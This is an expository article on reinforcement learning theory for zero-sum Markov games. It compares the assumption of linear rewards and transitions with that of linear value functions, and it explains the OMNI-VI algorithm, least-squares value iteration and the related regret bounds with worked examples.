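# Linear Function Approximation in Markov Games: Linear Rewards and Transitions versus Linear Value Functions

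## Markov games, value functions and linear features

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players who act at the same time in a shared environment. Their joint actions determine each player's reward and the state they all face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and reinforcement learning researchers now use it for board games, pursuit and evasion, and groups of robots. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP).

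Interesting games usually have far more states than a learner could visit. A common remedy describes each situation by a short vector of numbers, called its features, and assumes that some part of the game is a linear function of them. One version assumes this of the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Another assumes it only of the value functions, which measure the total reward a player can expect from a given point on. The two assumptions lead to very different theorems about how much data and computation learning takes.

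### A game of two steps

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, the min-player loses whatever the max-player wins. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps. At step $h$ in state $s$, the max-player chooses an action $a$ and the min-player simultaneously chooses an action $b$. The max-player receives the reward $r_h(s,a,b)$, and the next state $s'$ follows the distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b)$. A policy $\mu$ for the max-player assigns a probability distribution over actions to each step and state, and a policy $\nu$ does the same for the min-player.

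A small example is a variant of matching pennies with $H = 2$ and two states, open and closed. Play starts in the open state, where each player shows heads or tails and the max-player wins 1 if the sides match and 0 otherwise. The game stays open for step 2 if the max-player shows heads at step 1 and closes otherwise. Every reward in the closed state is 0, so both players know that heads is worth a little more to the max-player than tails.

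The value function $V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the max-player's expected total reward from step $h$ to the end, starting in $s$, when the players follow $\mu$ and $\nu$. The action-value function $Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same quantity when the players first choose $a$ and $b$, then follow their policies. If both players always show heads, the max-player collects 1 at each of the two steps, so $V_1^{\mu,\nu}(\text{open}) = 2$.

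That looks excellent for the max-player, but a min-player who knew the habit would show tails twice and hold the total to 0. A policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent is a best response. Write $V^{\mu,*}$ for the value when the min-player best-responds to $\mu$, and $V^{*,\nu}$ for the value when the max-player best-responds to $\nu$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. All Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value $V^*$, and every pair of policies satisfies $V^{\mu,*} \le V^* \le V^{*,\nu}$. The distance between the outer terms at the start of the game,

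$$\text{Gap}(\mu,\nu) = V_1^{*,\nu}(s_1) - V_1^{\mu,*}(s_1),$$

is the duality gap. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and a pair with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, read the gap as the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, the amount each would lose if the other switched to a best response. For the players who always show heads it is $2 - 0 = 2$, the largest gap possible in this game.

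A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint distribution, possibly correlated, over the players' actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed alternative. If both players earned 1 for a match, a public coin that told both which side to show would be a CCE, since each player would earn 1 by following it and only 1/2 by committing to heads. In the zero-sum game the same coin is not a CCE, because the min-player cuts the expected loss from 1 to 1/2 by ignoring it. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, and a CCE in which the players randomise independently is a Nash equilibrium. The weaker notion is useful because a CCE remains tractable to compute outside two-player zero-sum games, where computing a Nash equilibrium is for the most part infeasible, as Li, Chi and colleagues (2022) note in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*.

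### Four Bellman backups

Nobody needs to simulate whole games to compute values. A Bellman backup computes $Q$ at one step from $V$ at the next:

$$Q_h(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b)}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_{H+1} = 0.$$

Every kind of backup includes this line, but how $V_h$ is computed from $Q_h$ depends on which players are optimising.

**A fixed pair of policies.** Here $V$ is a plain average:

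$$V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu_h(s),\, b \sim \nu_h(s)}\big[Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)\big].$$

Suppose both players toss a fair coin at each step of the example. At step 2 the open state is worth 1/2 and the closed state 0. The backup then gives these values of $Q_1$ in the open state:

| | Min-player shows heads | Min-player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Max-player shows heads | 3/2 | 1/2 |
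| Max-player shows tails | 0 | 1 |

The average of the four entries is 3/4, the value of the game under coin tossing.

**A best response to a fixed opponent.** The optimising player takes the best action against the opponent's average behaviour. For the max-player,

$$V_h^{*,\nu}(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu_h(s)}\big[Q_h^{*,\nu}(s,a,b)\big],$$

and for the min-player a minimum over $b$ replaces the maximum over $a$. Against a coin-tossing min-player, heads at step 1 is worth 1 and tails 1/2, so the best response earns 1. Against a coin-tossing max-player, both columns of the table average 3/4, and the min-player can do no better than that. The coin tossers therefore have a duality gap of $1 - 3/4 = 1/4$.

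**The minimax value.** Now both players optimise, and the max-player must choose a distribution $p$ over actions:

$$V_h^{*}(s) = \max_{p} \, \min_b \, \sum_a p(a)\, Q_h^*(s,a,b).$$

*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013; first appeared in 2002) solves this step with a linear program that finds the largest $v$ and a distribution $p$ such that $\sum_a p(a) Q(s,a,b) \ge v$ for every $b$. In the example, step 2 in the open state is matching pennies, which has value 1/2, so the table above also gives the equilibrium values $Q_1^*$. At step 1 the max-player shows heads with probability 1/2 and the min-player with probability 1/4, which gives both rows the same expected value, 3/4. The max-player has to randomise, since any deterministic policy guarantees it a total of 0.

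**The single-player maximum.** In an MDP there is no opponent, and the backup ends with

$$V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a).$$

If the min-player in the example could only show heads, the max-player would show heads twice and earn 2. This requires neither randomisation nor a linear program.

### Features and least-squares value iteration

A learner that stores $Q$ as a table keeps one entry for every state and pair of actions at every step. For this tabular setting, Li and colleagues give an algorithm that uses a simulator to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game from about $H^4 S (A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions. A lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors, so the dependence on $S$ is unavoidable without further structure. Many problems have far too many states for this.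 Jamieson's University of Washington lecture slides, *Linear Function Approximation*, put the number of possible Atari frames at about $10^{60{,}000}$. In a space that large, as *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) points out, a learner will never come near most states.

Features let the learner carry over what it finds in one state to others. A feature map $\phi$ is a known function that turns a state and the chosen actions into a vector of $d$ numbers. A function $Q_h$ is linear in $\phi$ if some weight vector $w_h$ satisfies

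$$Q_h(s,a,b) = \langle \phi(s,a,b), w_h \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(s,a,b)\, w_{h,i}$$

for all states and actions at once. The features themselves can be highly nonlinear in the raw description of the state, for instance polynomials or the outputs of a trained neural network. Only the weights are unknown. A table is the special case with one indicator feature per entry.

Two features are enough for the example. Let $\phi_1 = 1$ if the state is open and the sides match, let $\phi_2 = 1$ if the state is open and the max-player shows heads, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then $Q_1^* = \phi_1 + \tfrac12 \phi_2$ reproduces every entry of the table above, and $Q_2^* = \phi_1$. This representation uses two weights per step instead of eight table entries.

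Least-squares value iteration estimates such weights from data, working backwards from the last step. At step $h$ the learner has observations $(s_i, a_i, b_i, r_i, s_i')$ and an estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the step it has just fitted. It forms a target for each observation and solves a linear regression:

$$y_i = r_i + \hat V_{h+1}(s_i'), \qquad \hat w_h = \arg\min_w \sum_i \big(\langle \phi(s_i,a_i,b_i), w\rangle - y_i\big)^2.$$

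The learner then computes $\hat V_h$ from the fitted $\hat Q_h$, taking the minimax value in a zero-sum game or the maximum over actions in an MDP, and moves to step $h-1$. It does not need to estimate transition probabilities.

In the example, the rewards at step 2 give the weights $(1, 0)$, and the minimax step gives $\hat V_2(\text{open}) = 1/2$ and $\hat V_2(\text{closed}) = 0$. Suppose the learner has seen only two outcomes at step 1. When both players showed heads, the features were $(1,1)$ and the target was $1 + 1/2 = 3/2$. When both showed tails, the features were $(1,0)$ and the target was $1 + 0 = 1$. The only weights that fit are $(1, 1/2)$, and they correctly predict the targets for the two combinations the learner has never seen.

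The average of the regression targets at $(s,a,b)$ is the Bellman backup of the *estimated* next value. This backup need not equal $Q_h^*$, so the regression works only if the backup is also linear in $\phi$. Otherwise no weights fit it, even when $Q_h^*$ itself is exactly linear. The condition holds in the example, because the backup is $\phi_1 + x\phi_2$ for any number $x$ the learner has estimated for the open state at step 2. When the condition fails, the error at each step carries into the targets of the step before. For MDPs, Jamieson proves that the value lost by the final policy is at most twice the sum over steps of the largest backup error.

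### Data, access and computation

How much data a learner needs depends on how it can obtain the data. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) distinguish three kinds of access in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* In online play, the learner starts each round at the beginning and sees only the states that play leads to. With a generative model, it has a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any state and actions it queries. With known transitions, it also has the full transition function and must learn only the rewards. In the example, an online learner can gather data about the open state at step 2 only after the max-player has shown heads, whereas a learner with a simulator can query that state directly.

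Each kind of access on this list is at least as powerful as the one before it, so an algorithm for online play also works with a simulator, and a proof that learning is impossible with known transitions also applies to the other two. Simulators are often unavailable in practice, but *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that theorists study them to separate the statistical limits of learning from the difficulty of exploring.

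Sample complexity is the number of rounds of play or simulator queries a learner needs to find, with high probability, an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium or, in an MDP, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. With linear features, the goal is a sample complexity that is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and independent of the number of states. A sample complexity of $2^d$ is also independent of the number of states, but it exceeds $10^{30}$ at $d = 100$.

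An algorithm that runs in polynomial time uses polynomially many samples, because reading each sample takes time. The converse does not hold, because the data may determine the answer while computing it remains intractable. Du and colleagues count only samples, not running time. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, present a class of MDPs that a learner can solve with polynomially many queries but not in polynomial time, unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Games require additional computation even where polynomial time is possible. Lagoudakis and Parr note that an earlier method for a simple soccer game, run for a million learning steps, had to solve a million linear programs.

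### Single-player problems inside games

Any MDP can be turned into a zero-sum Markov game by adding a min-player whose actions have no effect. The game has rewards $r_h(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a)$, transitions $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a,b) = P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and features $\phi(s,a,b) = \phi(s,a)$. Every value function of the game then equals the corresponding value function of the MDP, and whatever was linear stays linear with the same weights. The duality gap of a pair $(\mu,\nu)$ is the amount by which $\mu$ falls short of the optimal policy. An algorithm that finds approximate equilibria in such games therefore solves the MDP with the same data and essentially the same computation, so a lower bound for MDPs also holds for games. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (Chen, Zhou and Gu, 2021) uses this construction to extend a lower bound to games whose transition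 probabilities are a weighted mixture of known functions.

Positive results for MDPs do not extend as easily to games. Fixing one player's policy turns a game into an MDP for the other player, as *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) explains, but the features of that MDP are averages of $\phi$ over the fixed player's actions. A learner who does not know the opponent's policy therefore does not know the features, and if both players are learning, the MDP changes as their policies change.

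In an MDP, a fixed dataset that covers the optimal policy is enough to learn a good one. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses a one-step game to show that covering the equilibrium is not enough with two players. The max-player chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the min-player between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The data give the rewards for $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, which are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but not the reward for $(a_2,b_1)$. If the missing reward is 0, the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$. If it is 1, the equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$. The data cover both pairs, but no amount of such data can distinguish the two games, and any answer has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of them. To confirm an equilibrium, a learner needs to know what happens when each player deviates from it while the other does not.

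Exploration also needs new methods in Markov games. The usual method in an MDP is optimism, in which the learner acts on an upper estimate of $Q$ and so tends to try actions it knows little about. In a zero-sum game, the max-player needs an upper estimate and the min-player a lower one. Because the two estimates differ, the players face a matrix game at each state that is no longer zero-sum, and finding its Nash equilibrium is hard in general. Xie and colleagues showed that computing a CCE of the matrix game instead is enough. Games also require stronger assumptions about function classes. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) requires a class that contains the equilibrium's $Q$-function and the $Q$-functions of best responses to the policies that the class induces.

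Xie and colleagues assumed that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in $\phi$, which defines a linear Markov game and makes the $Q$-function of every pair of policies linear. They noted that this assumption is strictly stronger than linear value functions, but thought efficient algorithms likely need it because of a lower bound by Du and colleagues for MDPs whose value functions are only nearly linear. That bound does not apply when value functions are exactly linear. Exact linearity can be required of the equilibrium's value function alone, of every policy's value function, or of every function that a Bellman backup produces from a linear function. The question is which part of the game must be linear for a learner to find an equilibrium with a feasible amount of data, and whether linearity in that part also makes the computation feasible.

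## Linear rewards and transitions: tabular games, linear MDPs and zero-sum games

Xie and colleagues placed their linearity assumption on the game itself. At every step $h$ there is a vector $\theta_h$ of $d$ numbers and, for each possible next state $s'$, a vector $m_h(s')$ of $d$ numbers such that

$$r_h(s,a,b) = \langle \phi(s,a,b), \theta_h \rangle, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a,b) = \langle \phi(s,a,b), m_h(s') \rangle$$

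for all states and actions. A game with this property is a linear Markov game. The learner knows $\phi$ but neither $\theta_h$ nor $m_h$. (Most papers write $\mu_h$ for $m_h$, which would clash with the max-player's policy $\mu$.) The entries of $m_h(s')$ may be negative as long as the products are probabilities. With a continuum of states, $m_h$ becomes a vector of signed measures, and the sums over $s'$ become integrals.

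The number of unknowns in such a game grows with the number of states, because $m_h$ has $d$ entries for every state. With infinitely many states, no finite amount of data determines all the transition probabilities. Learning is still possible because a Bellman backup uses these probabilities only to average the value of the next state, and with linear transitions that average depends on only $d$ unknown numbers.

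### Every backup is linear

Take any bounded function $V$ on the states. Its expected value after the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s') = \Big\langle \phi(s,a,b),\ \sum_{s'} V(s')\, m_h(s') \Big\rangle.$$

The sum on the right does not depend on $s$, $a$ or $b$, so the expected next value is linear in $\phi$, with the sum as its weights. This holds for any bounded $V$, which need not be linear, continuous or the value of any policy. Adding the reward shows that the backup of $V$ is also linear in $\phi$, with weights $\theta_h + \sum_{s'} V(s')\, m_h(s')$.

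Lemma 1 of Xie and colleagues is the case $V = V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}$. For every pair of policies,

$$Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b) = \langle \phi(s,a,b), w_h^{\mu,\nu} \rangle, \qquad w_h^{\mu,\nu} = \theta_h + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}(s')\, m_h(s').$$

A best response is a policy, so $Q^{*,\nu}$, $Q^{\mu,*}$ and the equilibrium's $Q^*$ are linear too. Xie and colleagues scale the features to length at most 1, and $\theta_h$ and $\sum_{s'} m_h(s')$ to length at most $\sqrt d$, so every weight vector $w_h^{\mu,\nu}$ has length at most $2H\sqrt d$.

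With its two features, the two-step variant of matching pennies almost satisfies the assumption. The game stays open exactly when $\phi_2 = 1$, so $m(\text{open}) = (0,1)$ works. But in the closed state both features are 0, so no $m(\text{closed})$ can give probability 1 of staying closed. Adding a third feature that always equals 1 fixes this, with $m(\text{open}) = (0,1,0)$, $m(\text{closed}) = (0,-1,1)$ and $\theta = (1,0,0)$. The value functions of this game were linear without the third feature. In every linear Markov game, some fixed linear combination of the features must equal 1 everywhere, because the transition probabilities sum to 1.

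With the values $V_2(\text{open}) = 1/2$ and $V_2(\text{closed}) = 0$, the formula gives the weights $(1, 1/2, 0)$, which match the $Q_1^*$ found earlier. The formula also works for an arbitrary function, such as $V(\text{open}) = -7$ and $V(\text{closed}) = 100$, which gives the weights $(1, -107, 100)$. When both players show tails in the open state, the features are $(1,0,1)$ and the prediction is 101. This is correct because the max-player wins 1 and the game closes, giving $1 + 100$.

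### Tables and the one-player case

Every finite game is a linear Markov game for a suitable $\phi$. Each combination $(s,a,b)$ gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. Then $\theta_h$ lists the rewards, and $m_h(s')$ lists the probabilities of reaching $s'$ from each combination. If both players have the action set $A$, the dimension is $d = |S||A|^2$. With 10 states and 3 actions per player, $d = 10 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 90$. Then $\theta_h$ has 90 entries, and $m_h$ has 90 entries for each of the 10 next states, 900 in all. A $Q$-function needs 90 weights per step, as many as a table has entries.

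These features do not generalise, because observing one combination changes only that combination's weight. The dimension also grows with the number of joint actions, so five players with 3 actions each would need $10 \cdot 3^5 = 2{,}430$ indicator features. Separate features for each player can avoid this growth.

A linear MDP is a linear Markov game with one player, so rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $\phi(s,a)$. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, $d = |S||A|$, which is 30 for 10 states and 3 actions. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also describes a case with infinitely many states, in which the features are nonnegative and add up to 1. One can then read $\phi_i(s,a)$ as the probability that the action leads to outcome type $i$, and the $i$-th component of $m_h$ as the distribution of the next state given that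 type. Suppose a taxi driver's choice of street determines the chances of ending up in each of five districts, and the next passenger depends only on the district. Five features then describe the transitions, even if there are infinitely many possible passengers.

The algorithm of that 2019 paper, LSVI-UCB, was the first for linear MDPs with polynomial running time and polynomial sample complexity that needed no simulator. It runs least-squares value iteration on all past data before each episode and adds a bonus to the fitted $Q$-function:

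$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{ \langle \phi(s,a), \hat w_h \rangle + \beta \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a)},\ H \Big\}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau} \phi_\tau \phi_\tau^\top,$$

where $\phi_\tau$ is the feature vector of the $\tau$-th past observation at step $h$. The inverse of $\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi$ acts as the number of past samples in the direction of $\phi$. With indicator features this is literally a count. After $n$ visits to a state and action the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, and the fitted weight is the sum of the $n$ regression targets divided by $n+1$. The learner then plays the action with the largest $Q_h$, which is either good or poorly explored.

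A learner's regret is the total amount by which its policies fall short of the optimum over $K$ episodes. Over $T = KH$ steps, LSVI-UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states and actions. Its running time grows with the number of actions but not with the number of states.

LSVI-UCB also tolerates small violations of the assumption. If the rewards and transition distributions are within $\zeta$ of linear ones, the regret rises by at most about $\zeta d H T$. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only when $\zeta$ is well below $1/(dH)$. It does not cover problems in which only the value functions are nearly linear, where Du and colleagues proved their lower bound.

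### OMNI-VI, step by step

Xie and colleagues extended this method to two-player zero-sum games in an algorithm called Optimistic Minimax Value Iteration (OMNI-VI). One learner controls both players for $K$ episodes. Before each episode, it works backwards from step $H$ and computes an upper estimate $\overline V_h$ and a lower estimate $\underline V_h$ of the value of each state it needs.

It begins with regression. Given $\overline V_{h+1}$ and $\underline V_{h+1}$, the learner fits two weight vectors to the same past data:

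$$\overline w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1} \sum_\tau \phi_\tau \big[ r_\tau + \overline V_{h+1}(s'_\tau) \big], \qquad \underline w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1} \sum_\tau \phi_\tau \big[ r_\tau + \underline V_{h+1}(s'_\tau) \big].$$

The function $\overline V_{h+1}$ contains the square root from the bonus, is clipped to the range from $-H$ to $H$, and averages over an equilibrium that can change abruptly from state to state. In general it is not the value function of any pair of policies.

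This is where linear transitions enter. They guarantee that the backup of $\overline V_{h+1}$ is linear all the same, with weights $u = \theta_h + \sum_{s'} \overline V_{h+1}(s')\, m_h(s')$. Since $\sum_\tau \phi_\tau \phi_\tau^\top = \Lambda_h - I$, substituting the backup into the formula for $\overline w_h$ gives

$$\overline w_h - u = -\Lambda_h^{-1} u + \Lambda_h^{-1} \sum_\tau \phi_\tau \Big[ \overline V_{h+1}(s'_\tau) - \mathbb{E}\,\overline V_{h+1}(s'_\tau) \Big],$$

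where the expectation is over the next state, given the state and actions of observation $\tau$. The first term is a small bias from the identity matrix in $\Lambda_h$, and the second is the noise of the random next states. Both shrink as data accumulate, so that with high probability

$$\Big| \langle \phi(s,a,b), \overline w_h \rangle - \Big( r_h(s,a,b) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\overline V_{h+1}(s')\big] \Big) \Big| \le \beta \sqrt{\phi(s,a,b)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a,b)}$$

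for every state and pair of actions, including those the players have never tried. Here $\beta$ is of order $dH$ up to logarithms. In the proof by Xie and colleagues, the step that does this work carries the remark that it makes "crucial use" of linear transitions.

The learner then adds the bonus $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ to one fitted function to get an upper estimate $\overline Q_h$, and subtracts it from the other to get a lower estimate $\underline Q_h$.

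Next the learner has to choose actions, and here games differ from MDPs. It seems natural to let the max-player solve the zero-sum matrix game with payoffs $\overline Q_h$ and the min-player the one with payoffs $\underline Q_h$. A small example shows how this fails. Suppose the learner knows three of the four payoffs in some state exactly and knows nothing about the last, except that it lies between 0 and 1:

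| | Min-player plays $b_1$ | Min-player plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Max-player plays $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Max-player plays $a_2$ | between 0 and 1 | 0 |

The upper estimate of the unknown payoff is 1 and the lower estimate is 0. With the upper estimates, the max-player can guarantee at most 0.5, by playing $a_1$. With the lower estimates, every strategy of the min-player limits the loss to 0.5, so it may play $b_1$. Both estimates at $(a_1,b_1)$ equal 0.5, so the learner concludes that it has found an equilibrium. If the unknown payoff is 1, the max-player could gain 0.5 by switching to $a_2$, but the learner would never detect this because it never visits $(a_2,b_1)$.

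OMNI-VI instead treats the state as a single matrix game in which the max-player maximises $\overline Q_h$ and the min-player minimises $\underline Q_h$. In this game $(a_1,b_1)$ is not an equilibrium, since the max-player would switch to $a_2$ for a payoff of 1. One equilibrium is $(a_1,b_2)$, which is also an equilibrium of the true game whatever the unknown payoff is. Another is $(a_2,b_1)$, which has the players try the one action pair whose payoff is unknown.

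The combined game is not zero-sum, so OMNI-VI computes a CCE, whose defining inequalities are linear in the joint distribution. With 3 actions each, the learner solves a linear program with 9 probabilities and 6 inequalities. Let $\sigma$ be the CCE at state $s$, and let $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$ be the averages of $\overline Q_h$ and $\underline Q_h$ under $\sigma$. If $\nu$ is the min-player's share of $\sigma$, that is, the distribution of $b$ alone, then

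$$\overline V_h(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\overline Q_h(s,a,b)\big] \ \ge\ \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu}\big[\overline Q_h(s,a',b)\big] \ \ge\ \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\big[Q_h^{*,\nu}(s,a',b)\big] = V_h^{*,\nu}(s).$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of a CCE, and the second holds because $\overline Q_h$ is an upper estimate. The symmetric argument shows that $\underline V_h$ lies below $V_h^{\mu,*}$, where $\mu$ is the max-player's marginal of $\sigma$. The duality gap of the independent policies $(\mu,\nu)$ is therefore at most $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$, even though the players drew their actions from the correlated distribution $\sigma$ while learning. This is why a CCE is enough to find a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game. The argument uses linearity only in the regression step.

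The CCE is necessary only because the learner explores. In *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) make the same linearity assumption but learn from a fixed dataset. Their algorithm solves two separate zero-sum matrix games at each state, one with a lower estimate for the max-player and one with an upper estimate for the min-player. The players don't need to coordinate because their policies don't have to reach informative states.

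### Why the equilibrium needs rounding

The standard noise bound holds for a function $V$ that the learner fixes before seeing the data, but $\overline V_{h+1}$ depends on the same episodes that the regression reuses. The usual remedy is to prove the bound for every function the algorithm could produce. This is feasible if every possible $\overline V_{h+1}$ lies close to a member of some finite collection of functions, called a cover.

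In an MDP the cover is easy to build because the value is $\max_a Q(s,a)$, which changes by at most $\eta$ if $Q$ changes by at most $\eta$ everywhere. A fine enough grid of $Q$-functions therefore yields a fine grid of value functions. The value of a zero-sum matrix game has the same property, but the value of a CCE in a game that is not zero-sum does not.

Suppose that at some state the max-player's action makes no difference. The upper estimate is 2 if the min-player plays $b_1$ and 1 if the min-player plays $b_2$, while the lower estimates are 0.01 and 0. The min-player minimises the lower estimate, so it plays $b_2$ and $\overline V = 1$. If new data raise the lower estimate for $b_2$ from 0 to 0.02, the min-player switches to $b_1$ and $\overline V$ jumps from 1 to 2.

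CCEs are still stable in a weaker sense. If two games have payoffs within $\eta$ of each other, a CCE of one is an approximate CCE of the other, where no player gains more than $2\eta$ by deviating. OMNI-VI uses this property by rounding $\overline Q_h$ and $\underline Q_h$ to nearby functions on a grid, computing a CCE of the rounded game, and averaging the original estimates under that distribution. Only finitely many rounded games exist, so the noise bound can cover all of them.

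The learner can round an estimate without listing the exponentially large grid, because a weight vector and a $d \times d$ matrix describe each estimate, and rounding their entries takes on the order of $d^2$ operations. With $\eta = 1/(KH)$, the rounding adds at most $8/K$ to the duality gap of each episode. The size of the grid matters more, because its logarithm is of order $d^2$, which raises $\beta$ from about $\sqrt d H$, the value for a fixed function, to about $dH$.

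Xie and colleagues left open whether a better analysis could avoid the rounding. Switching to Nash equilibria would not remove the instability, because arbitrarily small changes in estimated payoffs can make a Nash equilibrium change abruptly, as Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The paper instead uses an equilibrium in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best one and also guard against risk. This equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs, but it coincides with a Nash equilibrium only in the limit of perfectly rational, risk-neutral players.

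### The bound and its distance from the optimum

The difference $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$ is, up to random fluctuations, at most four times the sum of the bonuses along the path of play. Each visit in some direction of feature space shrinks later bonuses in that direction, so the sum of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$ over $K$ episodes grows only as $\sqrt{dK}$. Multiplying by $H$ steps and by $\beta \approx dH$ gives

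$$\sum_{k=1}^K \text{Gap}(\mu^k,\nu^k) \ \lesssim\ dH \cdot H \cdot \sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K} = \sqrt{d^3H^3T}.$$

The learner can compute $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$ after every episode, so it can choose the policy pair with the best guarantee. That pair is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium after about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The computation is polynomial in $d$, $H$, $K$ and the number of actions because the learner solves matrix games only at states it has visited.

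The same bound holds in turn-based games, where the CCE reduces to a maximum or a minimum. It also holds when the learner controls only the max-player and faces an arbitrary opponent. The regret then compares the learner's reward with the equilibrium value, and the algorithm solves zero-sum matrix games using only the upper estimate, without rounding.

The OMNI-VI regret bound is loose for indicator features. In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave $\sqrt{H^2SABT}$ as the best regret for tabular zero-sum games with $S$ states and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players. With 10 states, 3 actions per player and $H = 10$, the OMNI-VI bound is larger by a factor of $d\sqrt H \approx 285$.

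Xie and colleagues could compare their result only with lower bounds for special cases, $\sqrt{dH^2T}$ from tabular MDPs and $d\sqrt T$ from linear bandits, which are one-step problems with linear rewards. The bandit bound does not apply directly, because some linear combination of a linear MDP's features must always equal 1, and the standard hard bandit problems violate this. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) got around this by constructing an MDP that contains about $H/2$ hard bandit problems in a row. Every algorithm has regret of order at least $dH\sqrt T$ on this MDP, which can be written as a linear MDP. Chen and colleagues extended the bound to zero-sum games and argued that it also holds for linear Markov games. The regret bound for OMNI-VI is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$.

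For linear MDPs this gap has closed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order $dH\sqrt T$ for large $K$. The algorithm saves a factor of $\sqrt H$ by giving less weight in the regression to observations whose next value is highly variable. It saves a factor of $\sqrt d$ by separating the noise in the fixed function $V^*$, which requires no cover, from the noise in the difference between the estimate and $V^*$, which shrinks as the estimate improves. This separation requires that the upper estimate never rise from one episode to the next, so the algorithm takes the minimum with the previous estimate. It updates the estimate only about $\log K$ times.

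An earlier paper, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), had announced the same rate, but He and colleagues found an error in its proof, which its authors later repaired with the rare-update technique. In this paper's theorem, the leading term dominates only once $T \ge H^{10}d^{16}$, which is $10^{26}$ steps when $d = H = 10$.

When only the final policy matters, a learner can also do better than $d^3$. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for a linear MDP from about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. It also proves that some problems require $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which settles the dependence on $d$. The most recent advance, *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026),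 gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with regret growing as $\sqrt K$ for linear MDPs in which an adversary changes the losses between episodes and the learner sees only the losses it incurs. The theorem does not carry over to Markov games, because the opponent's actions also change the transitions.

For linear games, the 2020 bound still appears to be the best for an efficient algorithm that explores on its own. The bound of Gonzales and colleagues still has the factor $\sqrt{Kd^3H^3}$. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, study games with uncertain transitions and do not claim a better rate for ordinary games.

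The method of He and colleagues runs into a problem in games because tightening the estimates can raise $\overline V$. In an MDP, lowering $\overline Q$ cannot raise its maximum, but in the example with the jumping CCE, a tighter lower estimate raised $\overline V$ from 1 to 2. Taking the minimum with an earlier $\overline V$ does not help, since that bound holds for an earlier policy of the min-player.

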